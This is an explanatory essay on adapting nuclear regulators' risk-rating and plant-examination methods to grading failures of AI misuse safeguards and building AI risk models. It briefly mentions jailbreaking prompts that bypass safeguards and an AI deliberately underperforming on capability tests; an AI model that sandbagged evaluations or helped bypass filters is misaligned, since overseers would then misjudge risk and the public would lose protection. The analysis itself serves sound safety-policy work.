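- refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline
- account screening, which keeps suspicious customers out
- log review, which can cut off a user before the help is complete

Each layer fails one time in ten, independently of the others. With all four working, the end state occurs 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ times a year. Without the filter, the rate is 10⁻³. The incremental risk is therefore:

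(10⁻³ − 10⁻⁴) × 40/365 = 9.9×10⁻⁵

The chance that a serious attempt succeeded during those 40 days is about one in 10,000, because there was only an 11% chance that anyone made one and the other three layers would have stopped all but one in a thousand. The logs will probably contain no incident, even though the risk on the route was ten times its normal level. This estimate assumes that the layers fail independently, which favors the developer, since a cleverly disguised question might fool both the filter and the model.

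### Why reactor thresholds do not fit

On the NRC's scale, 9.9×10⁻⁵ is yellow, and one more day without the filter would have made it red. Using those colors here would be a mistake. At a reactor, a red finding means that one failing added more than the 10⁻⁴ a year that the agency's substitute goal allows for the whole plant. Nobody has set a comparable allowance for dangerous answers about biology. A successful biological attack could kill far more people than a reactor accident, but a person who gets such an answer might never manage to make a weapon.

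Limits in other industries are also tied to a particular harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly base their thresholds on what a model can do, without accounting for how likely harm is.

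The rating also depends on the unit for which risk is counted. The NRC counts risk per reactor, and a reactor is hard to divide, but a developer could easily divide an access route. If the developer split the route in the example into ten, each with a tenth of the attempts, the incremental risk on each would be 9.9×10⁻⁶, which is white on the NRC's scale, even though the total risk would be the same. A rater should therefore add up the risk across everything that the failing affected.

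The number can still be used to rank findings, even though it has no thresholds of its own. Under the same assumptions, a 40-day outage is twice as bad as a 20-day one, and an outage on a route with ten attempts a year is ten times as bad as one on a route with a single attempt.

### Uncertain baselines

The NRC takes its baseline rates mostly from the whole industry's operating history and adjusts them where a plant differs, for instance because hurricanes often cut its grid connection. By contrast, Murray and colleagues note that there are few data on harm directly linked to AI systems, though for biological weapons the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit. That limit applies to completed attacks and is of little use for estimating how many people tried to get help and were stopped.

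How much this matters depends on which number is wrong. If there were really five serious attempts a year in the filter example, both rates and the result would rise fivefold. An error in the baseline alone would hardly matter, since even omitting the baseline would only raise the result from 9.9×10⁻⁵ to 11×10⁻⁵. The filter was strong, so the baseline is much smaller than the degraded rate.

The baseline matters a great deal when the safeguard is weak. Suppose the filter had missed nine attempts in ten when it was on. The baseline would be 9×10⁻⁴, and switching the filter off for 40 days would add only 1.1×10⁻⁵. The finding would look one-ninth as serious because the filter was already nearly useless.

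This problem can be solved by taking "working as intended" to mean working as the developer committed to. If the developer had committed to a filter that stops nine attempts in ten, the baseline is still 10⁻⁴, and the poor filter was a failing for as long as it was in use. The NRC already works this way to some extent. A reactor operator can receive a finding for failing to meet a standard it set for itself, even if no regulation required it, provided it could have foreseen or corrected the problem. AI inspectors could treat developers' published safety commitments in the same way, although this would favor developers that promise little.

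### Attackers who notice the gap

A malicious user who discovers that a filter is off may well try harder and may tell others, whereas a storm is no more likely to hit a plant because its generator is broken. When the rate of attempts changes during a lapse, the rater has to apply the formula to each period separately and add the results. Suppose word gets out on day 10 of the outage, and attempts on the route then run at 20 a year instead of one. The first 10 days add 2.5×10⁻⁵. The other 30 days, with a degraded rate of 2×10⁻², add 1.6×10⁻³. The total is about 17 times the original result.

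Nuclear security inspectors face the same kind of adversary. Under the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026), they grade most physical security failings on how likely an adversary is to spot and exploit them and how badly this would undermine the plant's protection, then combine the two grades in a matrix. Weaknesses built into procedures or training generally count as more exploitable than one-off mistakes, because someone watching the plant could predict them. The longer such a weakness lasts, the more likely an adversary is to find it.

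The NRC is more lenient about brief gaps in physical barriers. If the operator deals with one within a set time, the finding is green, since an attacker would struggle to plan around it. AI inspectors should be wary of copying this rule, because testing whether a filter is on may take a single question, and an attacker with a list of questions ready needs no further planning. A better guide would be whether any customer could have stumbled on the gap or only someone with inside knowledge could have found it.

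### Harm that outlasts the repair

Fixing a filter stops further dangerous answers, but a thief who has already stolen weights from a server may misuse them for years after the server is fixed. The exposure time should still end at the repair, because it bears on the chance of a theft, while later misuse is one of the theft's consequences.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that poor access controls raise the chance of theft from one in 1,000 a year to one in 100, and that the developer fixes them after 40 days. The incremental risk is 9.9×10⁻⁴ expected thefts. It stops growing after the fix because the chance of a new theft returns to its usual level. The years of possible misuse after a theft should count toward how bad the theft is, and so should be reflected in the thresholds for that end state. But if an intruder has left a hidden way back in, the safeguard is still degraded, and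 the exposure time continues until someone closes that gap.

The NRC has a similar problem with sensitive documents about a plant's defenses, since disclosure can't be undone. When staff leave such documents unattended, the rating depends on what they contained, where they were left and for how long. A document on a desk in an unlocked building reaches white sooner than one in a drawer in a controlled area. An encrypted storage device can be left unattended longer than paper before it reaches white. Whether anyone read the material does not affect the rating, because the operator cannot necessarily control that. An AI inspector could similarly rate lax server security by the chance of theft it created, and record a confirmed theft separately as an incident.

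### Failings that degrade no single safeguard

Some failings do not fit the formula at all, such as when a developer reports an incident late or has no one clearly responsible for its safeguards. The NRC acknowledged in 2006 that its process could not analyze a general laxity about procedures. It also told staff not to write findings about anything as broad as "management weakness", since every fault at a badly run plant would then become part of one finding that might never end. The agency kept this rule for practical reasons but admitted that it was somewhat inconsistent, because a risk model ought to treat bad management as a common cause if it causes several faults.

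Sometimes an inspector can connect such a failing to a specific safeguard. Suppose the developer in the filter example required staff to test every filter every two days, and nobody did. The test would have limited the outage to two days, so the missed tests account for the other 38 days, or 9.4×10⁻⁵ of the 9.9×10⁻⁵. The update and the missed tests are overlapping causes of the same outage, so the inspector should not add the two figures.

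Where there is no such connection, a number would be made up. The NRC instead uses points for failings in the drug, alcohol and fitness checks on workers who build reactors. It sorts the requirements into three tiers by importance and adds points if an unfit person could have worked on equipment that matters to safety or security. An AI inspector could similarly give a skipped review more weight if it concerned a safeguard against catastrophic misuse. The resulting score would measure poor management and should not be compared with an incremental risk.

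### Incremental risk is not marginal risk

Incremental risk is easy to confuse with "marginal risk", which AI developers often discuss. Incremental risk compares a model with a degraded safeguard to the same model with that safeguard working, whereas marginal risk usually compares a world that has the model with one that has only the alternatives. "Baseline" therefore means something different in each comparison. Murray and colleagues use "baseline risk" to mean the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, which helps them estimate uplift, or how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than without it.

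Ziosi and colleagues found that developers measure marginal risk against different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release adds little risk compared with the last while the total risk rises unnoticed.

The same argument could distort the rating of a finding. The developer in the filter example might say that a rival's model would have given the same help anyway. If half of the users the developer failed to stop could have succeeded elsewhere, the outage increased the world's risk by only about 4.9×10⁻⁵. This may be a correct estimate of total danger, but it would be a bad rule for rating the developer's failing, because two careless developers could each cite the other and both get a lower rating.

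A better rule would follow the NRC's treatment of overlapping findings and assume that other developers' safeguards were working. Even then, the filter would protect very little if anyone could download an equally capable model with no safeguards. If so, the people who set the standard should reconsider whether to require the filter. Meanwhile, inspectors should rate its absence against the current standard.

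## Building scenario-based risk models for AI

Reactor analysts calculate incremental risk from two rates provided by the plant's PRA, one with the safeguard working and one without it. The closest equivalent for AI is a scenario-based risk model, which traces one path from an AI capability to a harm, with an estimate for each step. Few such models exist, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of established risk-analysis methods on frontier AI as still limited. Researchers built them mostly to inform decisions about releasing AI models and how much risk to accept. An inspector who uses one to rate a finding has to check how far its numbers can be trusted and whether it includes the safeguard that failed.

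### The six steps

The most detailed method comes from Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. For attacks that people carry out with an AI system's help, the calculation is:

annual risk = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt ten ransomware attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The annual risk is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $200,000, or $4 million. If AI raises the success rate to 5% and changes nothing else, the risk becomes $10 million, and the uplift is $6 million. The method separates the number of actors from the number of attempts each one makes because AI can affect them differently, by drawing in new attackers or by letting existing ones work faster.

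The analysts begin by choosing scenarios. They combine a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack, which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks. They keep those that are realistic, were common in past incidents and seem likely to be helped by AI. This favors familiar attacks, a bias Murray and colleagues accept because they are looking only 12 months ahead and expect novel attacks to make up a small part of the risk in that time.

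Next, they break each scenario into steps. An attacker might have to get into a network, move through it and then encrypt the files. If every step is necessary, the model multiplies their probabilities, each estimated assuming the previous step succeeded. If an attacker can try two independent ways in, with success rates of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Finer steps are easier to estimate and show where attacks usually fail, but they leave out more of the routes that real attackers might take. An expert asked about the whole attack would have allowed for those routes.

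The third step is to set the baseline, the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. The analysts take it from incident reports, crime statistics and case studies, and an expert reviews it. To test whether such a review catches errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with unusually good data.

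In the fourth step, they pick indicators, which are measurable facts about an AI system that can serve as proxies for its effect on attackers. They use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because these are cheap and work on many systems. Studies that compare people's performance with and without AI would be more informative, but are expensive and apply only to the system tested. A benchmark has to resemble the steps of the attack, and the best systems must still score well below the maximum, or it cannot distinguish between them.

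The fifth step links the indicators to the risk. For example, a panel of experts estimates how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware with an AI that could complete a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The panel repeats this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a curve relating benchmark performance to the probability that the group develops the malware.

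Finally, the analysts combine the estimates by simulation. Each estimate is a range, so a computer draws one value from each range, calculates the annual harm and repeats this many times. All the values in one draw come from the same expert, which preserves any general optimism or pessimism that expert has. An analyst could use the resulting distribution to say, for instance, that there is a 90% chance that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. The ranges cover only the experts' uncertainty about averages, so the method probably understates risks that come mainly from rare, enormous losses.

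### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They graded attackers from 1 (hobbyists) to 5 (the most capable states). They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of 14 tactics that hackers use.

| Scenario | Attacker grade | Estimated risk with 2025 AI, compared with no AI |
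|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Higher (largest increase) |
| Data theft using purchased passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing login details to sell | 2 | Higher |
| Denial of service | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher |
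| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

Seven of the nine scenarios showed uplift. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly improved attackers' chances of success or increased the damage. The estimates rose significantly further for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in the benchmarks.

The two decreases reflect how the estimates were made more than the effect of AI. Human experts estimated uplift only for ransomware against small companies, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the other eight scenarios. In the simulated estimates, the AI of 2025 hinders skilled attackers, which is possible. But the simulated ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which can lower an average even if the attack is not expected to become less harmful.

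To see how, take the formula that the models use for quantities such as ransom payments:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If a baseline range runs from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10, the average is 23.5. If a simulated expert then gives a range from 5 to 20 with a most likely value of 11, the average is 11.5. The most likely value has gone up, but the average has roughly halved because the top of the range has fallen from 100 to 20.

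Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers, but they think the models can help with comparisons, such as deciding which attacks or steps deserve attention first. An inspector should take the same view, because a model that cannot reliably show whether AI makes espionage more or less dangerous cannot support a threshold between two ratings.

The benchmark scores are also out of date. The "state of the art" in these models dates from October 2025, when the best results they used were 55% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and 12.5% on BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. Attackers now have access to much more capable systems, so the estimates for an AI that can do every task are probably more relevant. As systems approach full marks, the benchmarks stop meeting the method's requirements, and someone has to choose harder ones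 and consult the experts again.

### Bands instead of exact probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) keeps more of the nuclear approach but gives up on exact probabilities. An engineer can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and lines, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Its behavior can change with further training or a new release, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modeling such a system to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

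In their framework, PRA for AI, assessors therefore place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. They look for hazards by working through the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to their causes. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

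This search is much less likely than nine chosen scenarios to miss a whole category of harm, but it can produce more scenarios than anyone has time to assess. The bands also suit the evidence better. The NRC's colors are bands of the same width, although its analysts calculate a number first and then assign the color.

Starting with bands can hide the effect of a single finding. Suppose a developer has ten access routes like the one in the filter example, each with a normal rate of 10⁻⁴ successful attempts a year, for a total of 10⁻³. If the filter fails on one route, the rate there rises tenfold, but the total rises only to 1.9×10⁻³ and may well stay in the same band. A rater who looked only at the developer's overall band could conclude that the outage had made no difference. To avoid this, the rater would have to put the increase itself in a band or assess the affected route separately.

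### Networks built around a threshold

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues begin with the decision that a model is supposed to inform. They object that many capability limits set by AI developers have little connection to empirical evidence, and they want limits expressed as probabilities, so that crossing one could lead to a specific response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

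Jackson and colleagues propose to estimate these probabilities with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents an uncertainty, such as whether an attacker can write convincing phishing emails, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' states. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result, the network updates the probabilities of connected nodes. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but mainly to do the arithmetic for one attack at a time, whereas Jackson and colleagues want to represent the wider system, including the defenses. They illustrate the approach with phishing and do not propose a definitive threshold.

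The tables take a lot of work to fill in. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge both problems in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and report on a workshop with 22 experts. This group includes people who developed each of the three approaches, so much of its criticism concerns their own work.

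### Checking the models

An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods. No such record exists for catastrophic misuse of AI, and the models are meant to help prevent one from accumulating. Workshop participants did not solve this problem, but they suggested partial checks, such as testing whether the result depends heavily on one doubtful number, or whether the same factors remain the most important when the inputs change. These checks can reveal that a model is fragile, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

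Comparing individual steps with experiments would be more informative. For example, a controlled study can test a model's assumption that AI doubles a novice hacker's chance of breaking into a system. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such studies report their results. One of their models also predicts that once AI can complete all of BountyBench, each attacker will carry out many more attacks that combine encryption with data theft, enough that security companies should notice. This prediction can be tested, but the result will be hard to interpret because attackers' methods and AI systems are both changing quickly.

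Workshop participants also examined how the parameters in a model depend on each other. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that could be related, and a model with ten has 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, even though an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

The error can be large. Suppose an attack has four steps. Half of attackers have a strong AI and succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the other half have a weak one and succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate for the first step is 50%. An analyst who uses 50% for every step gets 0.5⁴, or about 6%, for the whole attack. The correct figure is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, which is about 33%.

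Murray and colleagues avoid some of this error by estimating each step's chance of success for a given level of AI capability, assuming the previous step succeeded. But they do not connect the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. They also point out that if tests fail to reveal what an AI can do, perhaps because it deliberately underperforms, every model that relies on those tests will underestimate the risk.

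Another weakness is that most of the models are snapshots. A real attack may last for weeks while the defenders respond, and both sides change their methods from month to month. Modeling these reactions would add more numbers that nobody can estimate well. The alternative is to rebuild the models often, but workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources. They generally preferred updating the models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI, to relying only on a fixed schedule. A recent snapshot may be good enough for rating a finding, because a 40-day outage leaves less time for conditions to change than the full year ahead that a forecast covers.

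Since any set of scenarios covers only part of the possible harm, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help someone choose between two safeguards, but it cannot show that a system's risk is acceptably low.

The total risk estimate may not even be a lower bound. It is one only if the estimates for the modeled scenarios are not too high, and the nine cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not adapt. Nobody knows whether these assumptions raise the total more than the missing scenarios lower it. Incomplete coverage is a smaller problem for rating a finding than for deciding on a release, because the only missing scenarios that matter to a finding are those in which the failed safeguard would have helped.

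The workshop's most useful suggestion for inspectors may be to use several models and check whether they produce the same ranking. Two models could give estimates of the damage from cyberattacks that differ tenfold and still both rank the loss of the same safeguard as worse than the loss of another. That would support ranking one finding above the other, but it would not establish the threshold for rating a finding "serious".

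### Harms that nobody has thought of

All these methods give probabilities only to events that somebody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the central difficulty with frontier AI. A regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to measure it. Many of the harms that AI might cause have not happened yet, and nobody has thought of them. Standard probability theory starts from a set of distinct outcomes, and *Dark Speculation* argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning if nobody can say what belongs in that set.

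They also warn against assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Choosing scenarios because they were common in the past, as Murray and colleagues do, invites this mistake.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated exercise to extend the list of imagined events, in which analysts would still use numbers. One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost. The organizer adds these estimates to those for events that have already happened, publishes the results and commissions another account.

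A US government program for terrorism insurance already does part of this. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that had never taken place, a car bomb with radioactive cesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the amounts of explosive and cesium and the direction of the wind.

The paper's mathematical model shows what this exercise could add. The expected annual loss from a type of catastrophe is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. An analyst who does not speculate may still happen to think of it, with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is too low by:

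(1 − π) × frequency × average cost

For example, a catastrophe that happens once in 1,000 years and costs $100 billion has an expected cost of $100 million a year. If the analyst has a 30% chance of thinking of it, the estimate of that cost will be too low by an average of $70 million a year.

This advantage depends partly on the paper's assumption that errors in the underwriters' estimates of losses average out to zero. Real underwriters might overestimate the losses in every vivid story about AI, or underestimate them in all of them, and writing more stories would not correct that. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates cannot be checked without a real catastrophe. They also note that people who have speculated at length may become too confident that they have imagined almost everything.

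An inspector can avoid part of the problem by choosing an early end state. If the risk model stops when a malicious user obtains dangerous help, nobody has to list everything the user might do with it. The inspector still has to consider the ways around the safeguards, and attackers will keep inventing new ones. These workarounds would be a good subject for the exercise. One team could describe how someone might discover and use a missing filter, and another could estimate how likely each account is.

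### Removing one safeguard

To rate a broken pump, a reactor analyst marks the pump as failed and runs the plant model again. The nine cyber models can't be used this way because they contain no AI safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they have got around a developer's safeguards or because they are using a modified system with public weights. The researchers left safeguards out because even leading systems were vulnerable to jailbreaking, the use of prompts that bypass an AI's restrictions. If an inspector used one of these models to rate a missing filter, the risk would be the same with and without the filter, so every such finding would have an incremental risk of zero.

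They suggest a remedy, which is to add a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This factor should apply only to the uplift, because criminals who cannot get help from the AI can still attack without it. In the ransomware example, the uplift with full access was $6 million a year. Suppose that 10% of the groups get access when a filter is working and all of them do when it is off. A 40-day outage then adds:

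(1 − 0.1) × $6 million × 40/365 = about $590,000

A single access factor is still too crude for most findings. If the filter fails but account screening works, the inspector needs a separate estimate for each layer and an allowance for tricks that would defeat several at once.

The Bayesian threshold approach comes closer to what an inspector needs, since its networks can include safeguards and other defenses as nodes. An analyst could set one node to "off" and compare the results. But a filter being off is also evidence that the developer is careless, so a network that treats the outage as ordinary evidence might raise the probability that nobody is checking the logs either. The NRC's practice is to rate one failing and assume that everything else is as available as usual. To follow it, the analyst has to switch the filter off without updating the probabilities of its causes, which Bayesian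 methods for modeling deliberate interventions allow. The inspector would also have to make sure that the developer's filter has its own node, separate from the many phishing defenses that belong to email providers and recipients.

Murray and colleagues mention another framework that includes safeguards, a safety case by Barrett and others. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one combines evidence about threats with evidence about the safeguards on a developer's programming interface to estimate risk numerically. In principle, an inspector could replace the evidence for one safeguard and recalculate the risk. Murray and colleagues caution that simple ways of combining the claims in a safety case often assume that the claims are independent, the same assumption made about the four layers in the filter example.

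PRA for AI would need more adaptation. According to Murray and colleagues, it estimates likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. That formula has no separate term for safeguards, so an assessor would have to estimate the probability of misuse twice, once with the filter and once without.

Developers could measure some of the inputs to these adapted models. They could send the same set of disguised requests through a system with the filter on and then off, and count how many more get through when it is off. The test would not measure how many people outside the company are trying to get such requests through.

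## Requiring developers to build risk models

An AI developer knows far more than any inspector about how its safeguards work and how often people try to get around them, so it is the obvious party to model the risk of its own systems. US reactor owners were in a similar position in the 1980s, when the NRC asked each of them to examine its plant. That work helped make the color ratings possible.

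### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system, and use it as a model for their own work on AI. An independent review group, the Lewis Committee, advised the NRC in 1978 to make more use of data from operating plants.

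The following year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum 2000), a Union of Concerned Scientists report that is highly critical of reactor PRAs, quotes NRC official Robert Bernero's 1983 account of what had gone wrong. Bernero said the nuclear community had been preoccupied with using PRA to judge plants against safety goals and had neglected using it to manage risks, even though that kind of work had anticipated an accident like the one at Three Mile Island.

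### A request to every plant

In 1985, the NRC concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk. But PRAs already done for some plants suggested that a systematic search would find weaknesses that owners could fix cheaply. In November 1988, the agency therefore issued Generic Letter 88-20, *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities*, which asked every owner to carry out such a search.

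Owners could use a PRA, a simpler method developed by the industry, or any other systematic method that the NRC accepted. The agency named three published handbooks as adequate guides for PRAs. It wanted the owners' own engineers to do as much of the work as possible, so that the lessons would reach the plant's procedures and training. Owners had to respond under oath and were expected to submit results within three years. The NRC estimated that each response would take 8,100 hours, or about four years' work for one person. For the 75 submissions it eventually received, that comes to roughly 300 person-years.

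The NRC started the examinations in August 1989 with *Initiation of The Individual Plant Examination For Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1989), which came with guidance on what to submit. Its later request, *Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1991), added hazards such as earthquakes and storms. According to Lochbaum, every owner chose to do a PRA. In 1996, the NRC was still reviewing some submissions, partly because owners had revised them (NRC, 1996).

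Each submission gave the plant's core damage frequency and the accident sequences that contributed most to it. It also listed the failure probabilities the analysts used for equipment and operators, and any weaknesses and improvements they identified. Owners kept the detailed workings rather than submitting them.

### What the owners found

The NRC compared the results in its report NUREG-1560, which it issued as a draft in 1996 and in final form in 1997. The 75 submissions covered 108 reactors, and owners had identified more than 500 possible improvements.

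Some fixes were very simple. At the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin, a flood in the turbine building's basement could have forced open the doors to rooms containing safety equipment, because the doors swung the wrong way. The owner's remedy was to reverse the doors. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, a ventilation failure in an electrical room could eventually have cut off power and cooling, so the owner wrote a procedure for cooling the room by other means. In the plant's model, this procedure reduced the core damage frequency about a hundredfold. That figure depends on the analysts' assumption that staff would carry out the procedure in time.

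Owners of boiling-water reactors, one of the two US types, had already made about 65% of the hardware changes they listed and 45% of the procedural ones when they submitted their results. The NRC thought the industry might not have made such changes without the examinations.

The owners were less consistent in deciding which weaknesses were serious. The NRC had asked them to report "vulnerabilities" but left them to define the word. Some used industry guidelines, some compared their results with the NRC's safety goals, and others looked at how much each weakness contributed to the plant's total risk. For about 30% of plants, the NRC could find no explicit criterion. One owner would call a weakness a vulnerability only if the owner had the highest confidence in the result. Only about a fifth of plants reported any vulnerabilities, and what one owner called a vulnerability another might not.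 The examinations were therefore much more useful for listing repairs than for grading problems.

### Identical plants with different numbers

The core damage frequencies also varied widely. The reported frequency was about 2×10⁻⁵ a year for each reactor at Dresden in Illinois, while the first figure for Watts Bar in Tennessee was 3.3×10⁻⁴. Camp, Dingman and colleagues found in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results* that most boiling-water reactors fell within a factor of ten of each other, with a few outliers. Pressurized-water reactors, the other type, had higher frequencies on average and varied a great deal even among similar designs.

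Part of this variation came from real differences between plants, including how many emergency generators they had, how long their batteries lasted and how much their safety systems depended on shared cooling water or ventilation. Camp and colleagues also attribute the variation to the analysts' assumptions and data, including the probabilities assigned to human error. Kukielka and Jebsen (1997), in *Comments on NUREG-1560, Vol.1, Draft*, likewise told the NRC that the results reflected analysts' differing views and methods as well as differences between plants.

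Lochbaum's comparisons of near-identical plants give some idea of how much the modeling alone could matter.

| Plants | What they have in common | Difference in calculated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Callaway and Wolf Creek | Same blueprints and materials | Some events 10 to 20 times likelier to cause core damage at Callaway |
| Indian Point 2 and 3 | Same designer, neighboring sites | Core damage 27% likelier at Indian Point 3 |
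| Sequoyah and Watts Bar | Same design, same owner | Core damage about nine times likelier at Watts Bar, later revised to about twice |

At Callaway, the event most likely to damage the core was a burst pipe flooding Room 3101, which contains electrical equipment. Wolf Creek has the same room with similar equipment, but its analysts estimated that core damage from a flood there was one-tenth as likely. A tenfold difference spans a whole color band, so if inspectors had relied on the owners' models, the same failing in Room 3101 could have received a worse color at one plant than at the other.

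Some of the inconsistency came from how owners defined the end state, core damage. Some defined it by the water level in the reactor vessel, and others by the temperature or oxidation of the metal around the fuel.

The Watts Bar revision looks more suspicious. The first figure was more than three times the NRC's substitute goal of 10⁻⁴ a year, and the revised figure, 8×10⁻⁵, was just below it. Lochbaum takes this as evidence that owners could adjust a model until it gave the answer they wanted. But he does not go through the individual changes, so some or all of them may have corrected real errors. The owner had also submitted the original, unfavorable figure itself.

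Lochbaum's more general complaint is that probabilistic risk assessments assumed plants were in better condition than they were. Most left out aging equipment and design mistakes, although owners reported hundreds of design problems a year. The regulator's own analyses could have the same fault. One NRC study of a pool for used fuel assumed that workers would act as soon as the water reached 125 degrees Fahrenheit. Lochbaum, one of the engineers who challenged the study, says the plant had no instruments to measure the water temperature. By his estimate, the assumption made an accident look at least ten times less likely. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting log review as a safeguard when nobody has time to read the logs.

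### From plant models to color ratings

In August 1995, the NRC adopted a policy statement calling for more use of PRA throughout its work, as far as the methods and data allowed. PRA was meant to supplement the agency's existing engineering rules and defense in depth, not replace them.

The models also needed better checking. In 1988, the NRC had asked owners only for an independent review by their own staff. The NRC wrote that its own reviews of the later examinations of external hazards "did not attempt to validate or verify" the results. In the draft of NUREG-1560, it described a much stricter peer review, in which a team of specialists would meet at the plant, question the analysts and check selected parts of the model in detail. Each reviewer would normally have at least five years' experience of the relevant work at several plants. Neither the organization that built the model nor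 other plant owners could take part.

The NRC also built its own standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) models. By the mid-2000s, it had them for all 103 operating plants and could feed in industry-wide data on power cuts. Their common format removes some of the variation between owners' methods. The models also let the agency check an owner's claim that a failing was harmless.

The NRC had been using imperfect risk models to issue colors for about four years before it endorsed a formal quality standard for them. Lochbaum quotes the agency as acknowledging in 1998 that it had neither written a PRA standard nor endorsed one from the industry. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one in 2002, and the NRC endorsed it, with some reservations, in a 2004 regulatory guide.

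The NRC issued its first color ratings 25 years after the Reactor Safety Study and more than 11 years after Generic Letter 88-20. If an AI regulator made a similar request today and took as long as the NRC did after its letter, it would start rating findings in 2038. The work could go faster, because much of the nuclear delay came before the NRC asked every plant for an examination. But reactor analysts had records of equipment failures, and the plants they modeled changed slowly.

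### What the law asks of AI developers

The closest thing to Generic Letter 88-20 is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 3.3 commits signatories to modeling systemic risks with methods that are at least "state of the art", but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define this term and that experts disagree on what it means. Developers may express the resulting estimates in words or as a risk matrix, without giving probabilities.

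California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach and also requires developers to report serious safety incidents. Neither law prescribes a method for modeling risk.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a California developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of fines could discourage risk modeling, because the state can enforce a commitment to a detailed method much more easily than a promise to consider risks "as appropriate."

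### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median overall score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A developer that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Meta scored highest on risk modeling with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%, while the others scored between 4% and 29%. Meta describes specific ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network. No developer published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were. Reactor owners, by contrast, had to give the NRC the frequencies of their main accident sequences and the numbers used to calculate them.

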